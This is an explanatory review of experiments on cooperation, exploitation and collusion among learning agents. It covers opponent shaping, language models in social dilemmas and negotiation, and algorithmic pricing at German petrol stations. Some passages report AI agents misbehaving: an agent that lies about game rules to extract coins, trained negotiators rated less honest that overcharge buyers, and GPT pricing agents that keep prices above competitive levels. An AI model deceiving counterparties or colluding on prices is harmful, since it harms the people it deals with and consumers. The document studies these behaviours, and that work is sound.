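The M-FOS results show most clearly how much an agent's cooperation depends on its training opponents. The M-FOS agents in the tournament had trained only against naive learners, and when they played copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, they had nearly the lowest payoff of any entrant. The pairs that trained first against naive learners and then against each other cooperated almost completely. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) describes the same difference, with agents exploiting their opponents after the first kind of training and reciprocating after the second.

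Training against naive learners can also lead to results that are bad for everyone. In Chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER learned to drive straight because naive learners swerve. DUOS didn't swerve for M-FOS or SHAPER, so the two sides usually crashed. Each side's payoff averaged 0.3 or less per round, when both could have had 3 by swerving.

These experiments show that agents with separate selfish objectives can learn to cooperate. They can't show how often this would happen outside the laboratory, where agents have more than two possible moves, may face many others at once, and can't choose whom the others trained against. A firm whose customers or competitors adapt naively would have a financial reason to train an agent that exploits them. LOLA, M-FOS and DUOS all learned to exploit naive learners with no change to their objectives.

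## Experiments on language-model agents in social dilemmas

Unlike most of the networks in the previous section, language models start with behavioural tendencies, which they acquire from human text and then from further training to be helpful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one comparison in which three earlier models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma at least as much as a typical person. If such tendencies persisted when agents were trained on separate rewards, the agents might reach good compromises without a special learning rule.

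In prompting experiments, researchers give an already trained model the rules of a game and record its choices. In training experiments, they also change the model's parameters to raise its reward in the game, which tests more directly whether its existing habits persist through this training.

### Prompted models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas in every possible pairing or group, with instructions to maximise their own points. In single games, five of the six almost always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

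Reasoning can make language models less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o in a one-round public goods game with groups of four, using 100 trials per condition. The model cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it first reasoned in 15 steps. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation in public goods games where older models did. But Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defected even without reasoning. They speculate that newer models learned this behaviour from training on written reasoning.

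Defecting in a single game was consistent with the instruction to maximise one's own points. When choices have later consequences, poor reasoning can prevent cooperation. In GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource such as a fishery, only a few models avoided depleting the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to models not working out the long-term effects of taking too much.

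Tewolde and colleagues also changed the rules to give selfish players a reason to cooperate. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners, with access to their records | 0.23 to 0.32 | not measured |
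| Repeated game with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator that plays for those who delegate | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. These results fit the idea that agents that can make binding agreements will reach a compromise, although here the experimenters supplied the enforcement.

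Some current models also help others at their own expense. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent can keep a reward of 0.35, or give it up and lose a further k to discover a hazard facing another agent. Helping earns the agent a share α of a team benefit worth 1, so it gains by helping only if α exceeds 0.35 + k (0.45 when k = 0.1).

Malenfant collected 3,015 decisions from each model with the partner's behaviour fixed. GPT-5.6 Sol switched between helping and not helping very close to the predicted point. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, even though both correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff. In their written explanations, they sometimes put the other agent's safety first.

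This willingness to help depended on the setting. When two copies of Fable 5 played the whole game without a scripted partner, they paid to help in only 5.6% of cases at k = 0.15. The model's generosity in the fixed-partner test therefore doesn't reliably predict how it behaves in a group.

### Memory and post-training

Training can weaken cooperation even without rewards from a game. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of each of seven small open models. The base version was trained to predict text, the second was also trained on example answers, and the third was trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty.

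*The Memory Curse* (2026) had already shown that seeing more past rounds can reduce cooperation. In six games with two choices, Liu and colleagues found that the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point for the base versions of the models, 8 points after training on example answers, and 11 points after the final training stage. A longer history may reduce cooperation because it contains more defections to respond to, and two copies of a model that retaliate can keep each other defecting.

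The base versions may have cooperated more partly because they were indifferent to the payoffs, rather than kind, and training may have removed that indifference. In one game, players could pay to give the others a larger benefit. The base versions paid 53% to 54% of the time, however large the benefit, which is close to choosing at random. The final versions paid only 9% to 12% of the time.

### Training on separate rewards

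In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained language models on three two-player games of ten rounds each. One was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which they disguised by calling the moves A and B and leaving out the game's name.

In Split, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to an agent, and both agents know all the values. They simultaneously say how many of each they want, and if together they ask for more than there are, each gets a share in proportion to its request.

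Suppose there are ten of each item. Hats are worth 10 each to Alice and 1 to Bob, books are worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and balls are worth 1 to both. If both ask for everything, each gets half of everything, worth 50 + 5 + 5 = 60. If Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books and they share the balls, each gets 100 + 5 = 105. But if Bob asks for everything while Alice still asks for only the hats and half the balls, he gets about 112 and she gets about 53.

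Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, while the other values them at 1. Each agent sends one message before they both request coins. Honest agents can let whoever values the coins more take them all, which earns each an average of 50 per round. If both always ask for all ten, they average 27.5. The agents see each other's hands and requests before the next round, so they can punish a lie.

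Piche and colleagues first trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters using ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximised only its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models initially cooperated enough to earn more than the payoff for mutual defection, but their payoffs then declined to that level. They also ended with the payoffs of greedy play in Split and Trust-and-Split, although the Qwen models briefly did better during training.

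The agents in Trust-and-Split kept telling each other their hands truthfully even after they stopped being generous and asked for all the coins. Once both always asked for everything, the messages no longer affected the division, so the agents lost no coins by telling the truth.

Agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards cooperated almost perfectly in Trust-and-Split, averaging 49.9. Against a greedy agent, however, the cooperative agent got 17.5 and the greedy one got 50.6.

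### Cooperation that resists exploitation

Piche and colleagues therefore used Advantage Alignment, whose extra term encourages an agent to reciprocate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times on each game, then tested each trained agent in 256 games per pairing. The table gives the trained agents' average payoff per round. The cooperative agent in Split is a fixed program, and the one in Trust-and-Split is the agent trained on summed rewards.

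| Agent | Split, with itself | Split, against a greedy agent | Trust-and-Split, with itself | Trust-and-Split, against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 82.5 | 82.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | 127.5 | 68.3 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 109.8 | 82.0 | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from full cooperation but lost little to greedy agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, its agents cooperated with each other, and when they faced an agent that always defected, they stopped cooperating after the first round. They were not entirely fair, since in Split they got 134 against an agent that always cooperated, which got 102.7.

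The averages combine successful and failed runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs ended at the greedy payoff, which implies that the other six averaged about 46. Two runs in Split also ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues removed the extra term from the learning rule, every run in all three games became greedy. In Split, agents also had to train against older versions of themselves, because those that met only the latest version fell back into greedy play.

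They then trained new agents to exploit agents that were already trained. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to use little reasoning, a new agent began to gain an advantage in Trust-and-Split after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, which persuaded the larger model to ask for fewer. A new agent also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano in a single run.

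Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, new agents instead learned to cooperate, with results averaged over eight runs. The comparison between the two opponents is uneven because GPT-OSS-120B had no training on this game. A purely greedy agent would also be hard to exploit, so the stronger result is that the new agents cooperated, which means that cooperation was the most profitable reply to the fixed agent.

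Advantage Alignment needs the other agent's rewards during training to estimate how much each action helped or harmed that agent. After training, the agent sees only what any player would see. A company could therefore train an agent against copies of itself and release it to play strangers, but could not normally use a competitor's private rewards for training. The training settings may also need adjustment for other models. Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on an Olmo model, and all three runs ended in malformed text.

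### Steering another model's learning

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduces ShapeLLM, a method that adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. All the agents used the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and chose a one-word move in each round.

The naive learner updated its parameters after each game of 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five games. The shaper's prompt showed the latest moves and a count of all earlier outcomes, so the shaper could track how the other agent's behaviour changed.

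In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then much less. It held that lower rate while the other agent kept cooperating, and finally reduced it further. After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average payoffs per round over five training runs with a shaper. The comparison without a shaper used five or ten runs, depending on the game.

| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
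|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a changed reward for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The exploitation was severe, but the learners were weak. They could have protected themselves by always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma or by tossing a coin in matching pennies. More capable learners might be harder to steer.

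The Stag Hunt results are better evidence that shaping can help both agents. Naive learners usually ended up hunting hares, while the shaper led its partner to hunt stags, which gave both agents higher rewards. In the last row, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's reward so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. This result shows that a shaper can lead a selfish learner to cooperate, but not that a selfish shaper would have an incentive to do so.

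In another version, with the sum of both agents' payoffs as the shaper's reward, the equilibrium was for the shaper to cooperate while the other agent defected.

### Negotiation and trade

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies a seller and a buyer who exchange messages and simultaneous price offers for up to six rounds. If the seller's lowest acceptable price is $1 and the buyer's highest is $2, any deal creates a total gain of $1. The price only determines how they split that gain, so the outcome is Pareto optimal unless they fail to trade.

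The prompting experiments used five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with 80 trials for each combination of model and information condition. Almost every trial ended in a deal. When only one side knew both limits, the informed side got 28% to 42% of the gain, even though a language-model judge rated its messages as misleading on average. The uninformed side often opened with an extreme offer because it didn't know the other side's limit, while the informed side made softer offers and conceded more.

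Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to maximise its share of the gain. A trained buyer that knew both limits lowered the average price by 0.45 of the total gain, or 45 cents in the example. Trained sellers raised it by 0.35 or 0.47, depending on the training method. With the 0.47 increase, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. The judge also rated the trained agents as less honest, although deception was not part of the reward.

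Training one model to play both roles favoured the seller and led to fewer deals, which reduced the combined gain by up to 14% of the available total. Each agent learned to ask for a larger share, and together they sometimes lost the whole gain. There may still be a commercial reason to train such agents. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that a trained negotiator with 30 billion parameters gained more than twice as much as leading models, including GPT-5.4.

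High joint payoffs don't necessarily mean that agents have learned to cooperate. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small Qwen models in a simulated market where two traders privately know an asset's value. Large orders move the price against the traders, so both earn more if both trade less. In one version, each trader orders about 1.41 units per unit of value at the Nash equilibrium and 1.06 when the two maximise their joint profit.

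The smallest model learned to order a quantity equal to the value shown in its prompt. Its profit was 1.15 times the equilibrium profit, about the same as under the best agreement. To test whether the traders were enforcing an agreement, Tran and Yu copied a running market and forced one trader to order more for one period. The other trader did not respond, so the extra trading was profitable. The model also ordered the same amount when it was the only trader, so it had learned to copy a number rather than to cooperate with a partner.

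### Familiar games, short games and identical partners

Language models may have learned the answers to famous games from their training text. Tewolde and colleagues found that models performed best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this is partly because the game is common in that text. Piche and colleagues hid the game's name but kept its standard payoffs, which a model might still recognise. The greedy play in Trust-and-Split, a game they invented, is therefore stronger evidence about how training affects behaviour.

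Most of the training experiments had two players, who can respond directly to each other, but in a larger group, punishing one selfish agent may hurt everyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) had five prompted agents share a fishery and vote on rules that a program then enforced. When the fishery could not support all five, the agents readily proposed rules that would save the group by removing members but almost never passed them, a voting problem that two-player games don't have.

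The games were also short. Piche and colleagues used ten rounds and Garcia Segura and colleagues twenty, whereas agents working for companies might deal with each other for months. Liu and colleagues found that longer histories affected cooperation, so cooperation over ten rounds may not last.

Finally, many of the agents were copies of the same model. Copies tend to behave alike, which may make coordination easy, but they can also make the same mistake, as the two traders did. Tewolde and colleagues mixed models from different companies, and the average payoff in their repeated games was well below the payoff from full cooperation. None of these experiments involved training models from competing developers against each other while each developer kept its rewards private.

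## Observations of pricing algorithms and other agents in use

Competing petrol stations keep their profits private, and some now let software set their prices. If the software learns to avoid price wars, the stations earn more and drivers pay more, so cooperation between these agents is collusion. Petrol is also one of the few markets where researchers can see almost every price.

### German petrol stations

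Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change almost immediately to a government database, and websites and apps publish the prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these data to study what happened after AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

Stations don't disclose which software they use, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023) list four measures in a summary with the same title: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to oil prices and to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in summer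 2017.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's headquarters can subsidise software for reasons unrelated to local conditions. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, in which case the increase was almost 40%.

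An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), has more detail on single-station and two-station markets, although it used three measures instead of four and some of its estimates differ. Each market is a postcode. The margin, which is the pump price minus tax and the wholesale price, averaged about 8.4 cents per litre in two-station markets without software.

| Market | Change in margin, cents per litre | Distinguishable from zero? |
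|---|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | +0.3 | no |
| Two stations, one adopts | −0.8 | no |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 | yes |
| – in the first six months | +0.6 | no |
| – in months 7 to 12 | +1.2 | barely |
| – after more than a year | +3.9 | yes |

Stations without competitors did not gain, as they should have if the software had raised margins by predicting demand better. The delay suggests that the programs were learning something about each other. After two neighbouring stations had both adopted the software, the probability that one matched the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, with no similar change for price increases. Before adoption, the station that was usually more expensive undercut its neighbour on about 10% of days, but afterwards it almost never did. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned from each other's responses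 that undercutting is unprofitable, because the other station follows at once.

However, the researchers never saw the programs. A brand that changed its pricing policy in 2017 for another reason could produce the same sudden changes, and the brand-level prediction would not correct this error. One software company told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, although a trade magazine had reported its product was available there. The published description of that company's program doesn't mention experimenting with prices, which a program would normally need to do to learn to collude by trial and error.

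The most important result also rests on few markets, since only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets ever had two adopters. The margin of error around the 3.2-cent estimate runs from under 1 cent to more than 5 cents. The data are good evidence that competition weakened where all the stations changed how they set prices, but they can't show whether independent programs learned to cooperate or neighbouring stations had bought the same program.

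### Simulated sellers that punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed in simulations how programs could learn such behaviour without instructions or communication. Two sellers with a cost of 1 per item set prices again and again. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47, while one owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. The demand formula in the paper gives these profits for the first seller per 100 potential customers:

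| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.92** | 34 | 12 |
| **Seller charges 1.47** | 37 | 22 |

With only these two prices, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The simulated sellers could choose from 15 prices and used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of every price in every situation, where the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. After each round it updates one entry:

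new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor, set to 0.95. The sellers pick prices at random at first, then increasingly pick the price with the highest value in the table.

Calvano and colleagues measured the sellers' profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the profit they would make under a single owner. The sellers reached between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings. With the settings the paper examines most closely, two sellers reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%.

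To find out why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers forced one to lower its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller typically dropped to about 1.54 in the next round, and the two then returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases the price cut lost money overall. Sellers with no memory of past prices can't punish a price cut, and they priced almost competitively, as did short-sighted sellers. At δ = 0.35 the gain was only 16%, and rounding to the available prices could account for most of that.

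### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learners with copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market. They prompted each copy to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or identifying the competitor. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds.

Small differences in the wording of the prompts changed the prices that agents set. One prompt ended by repeating that the agent should not undermine profitability, and two agents given this prompt earned close to the profit that a single owner would have earned. Another prompt mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales, and agents given it set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. When an agent with the first prompt met one with the second, both priced above the competitive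 level, but the agent with the second prompt earned more.

The agents wrote plans for themselves between rounds, so Fish and colleagues could replace a plan and rerun the next decision. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the price by about 5% of the markup that a single owner would charge, and a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. This shows that the written plans influence prices and that trying to avoid a price war is part of the reason prices stay high.

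The evidence that the agents punish each other is weaker. A competitor's price cut of 10 cents was associated with a drop in the agent's next price of about 1 cent with the first prompt and about 0.2 cents with the second. Such small responses would do little to make undercutting unprofitable, so the agents may be avoiding a price war that their competitor would not have started.

The result also appeared with a later model. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the price a single owner would charge.

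### Objections to the simulations

The Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and often about a million, before their behaviour settled. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that German petrol prices change about once an hour. At that pace, a million rounds would take 114 years. Learning is slow partly because a rival that still picks prices at random doesn't punish anyone, so there is nothing to gain by cooperating with it.

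Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that firms could train their programs in advance. They tested advance training by pairing trained sellers with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Even so, petrol stations that changed prices nine times a day would have set only about 3,300 prices in the year before margins clearly rose. If their programs learned to collude, they did it a few hundred times faster than Q-learners starting from nothing. Language models avoid this slow learning, but German stations were not using them in 2017.

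Results also depend on the algorithm. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes one study in which a neural-network version of Q-learning didn't collude at all, and another in which a modified version colluded sooner but earned less in the end. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in commercial pricing.

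A more basic dispute is whether high prices need punishment at all. Suppose two sellers happen to raise their prices together. In the table of profits above, each now earns 34 at the high price, while its estimate for the low price is still 22, from when both were charging it. Undercutting would now earn 37, but a seller can discover this only by trying the low price again. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls this "spontaneous coupling", a term from earlier work by Banchio and Mantegazza, and proves that Q-learners can get stuck at high prices because they fail to discover that undercutting would be more profitable.

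Sellers can avoid this failure by calculating, after every round, what each of their other prices would have earned against the rival's actual price. This brings prices down to the competitive level when sellers are short-sighted, according to research reviewed in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). Calvano and colleagues reply that the collusion in their 2020 simulations is genuine, because the sellers respond to forced price cuts and set prices that depend on how much they value the future. This is a good defence of those simulations, but it doesn't extend to every algorithm that produces high prices.

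Fast software may also weaken competition without any collusive strategy. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, by Brown and MacKay, presents a theoretical model in which prices can rise when just one firm has faster software. The model also allows high prices when all firms have fast software, which fits the German stations better, since nothing changed there until every competitor had adopted the software.

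Customers pay the same high price whichever explanation is right, but the remedy may differ. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts. This test would flag the Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues, but not sellers that keep prices high only because they have stopped trying lower ones.

### Lawsuits and evidence from 2025 and 2026

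Most recent legal cases concern a simpler arrangement, in which competitors give private data to one software company and accept the prices it recommends. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) lists lawsuits alleging this for apartment rents, hotel rooms and the rates that health insurers pay. If the allegations are true, little learning theory is needed to explain the cooperation, because a program that receives every firm's data and recommends every firm's price is close to a single optimiser.

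Independent programs that learn to keep prices high are harder to prosecute. Clark and Ershov explain that in most jurisdictions a firm can adopt pricing software on its own without breaking competition law, because the law focuses on communication between competitors. Enforcers have nevertheless warned firms not to rely on this. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, a US Department of Justice official responsible for criminal enforcement said that "'The model did it' is not compliance".

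They also cite a 2026 study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This extends the evidence beyond petrol. But the faster growth could equally come from better forecasts of what customers will pay, an explanation that the comparison with single-station markets helped to rule out in Germany.

### Crawlers on a code-hosting site

Agents with separate owners can also fail to cooperate. AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that download web pages. In a March 2025 blog post titled *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, Drew DeVault, the founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, reported that crawlers were causing dozens of short outages a week, and that fending them off took 20% to 100% of DeVault's time in any given week. The crawlers ignored the file in which a site lists the pages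 they should avoid, and requested pages that take a lot of computing to produce. The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, so blocking them individually achieved little.

The crawlers' owners could have shared one copy of the code or agreed on a slower pace, which would have kept the site running for all of them. But a company that slowed down alone would have got its data later while the others carried on. Most of the harm also fell on SourceHut and its users, so the owners had less reason to cooperate than players in a prisoner's dilemma. DeVault's account shows that the owners had not restrained their crawlers, but not that the crawlers were learning.

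### Why sellers cooperate where other learners defect

The naive learners that Foerster and colleagues tested in the iterated prisoner's dilemma almost always ended up defecting, while simulated sellers in a similar dilemma kept their prices high. Repetition alone can't explain the difference, because both kinds of learner remembered the previous round and had nearly the same discount factor (0.96 for the naive learners and 0.95 for the sellers).

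The learning method affects whether agents cooperate, since Q-learners try every price many times before they settle, whereas naive learners follow the gradient from wherever they start. But *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews work that found Q-learning leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only for a narrow range of settings.

Another possible reason is that sellers can cooperate a little at a time. If both charge 1.47 and one raises its price to the next available level, about 1.51, it loses only 0.6% of its profit while the other gains about 7%. By comparison, in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates 10% of the time against a defector loses 10% of its payoff. The simulations give this explanation only limited support. When Calvano and colleagues offered 100 prices instead of 15, the profit gain fell from 85% to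 70%. But the larger table also left the sellers with less practice per entry, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smaller price steps.

The evidence is stronger for observability. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, and in others reviewed in *Algorithmic collusion*, sellers that can't see each other's past prices learn to compete. German petrol stations can see a competitor's price cut within minutes in a database that the government introduced to help drivers find cheap petrol. By contrast, requests from the crawlers visiting SourceHut were hard to trace to any company, so no company could tell whether the others had slowed down, or respond if they hadn't.

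Using similar software probably also helps agents cooperate. The main experiments on Q-learners and language models paired identical agents, and the trained Q-learners lost most of their gains, at least for a while, when they were paired with a new partner. In Germany, nobody knows whether neighbouring petrol stations use the same program. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would show whether margins rose only where stations shared a supplier or also where rival programs had to learn about each other.
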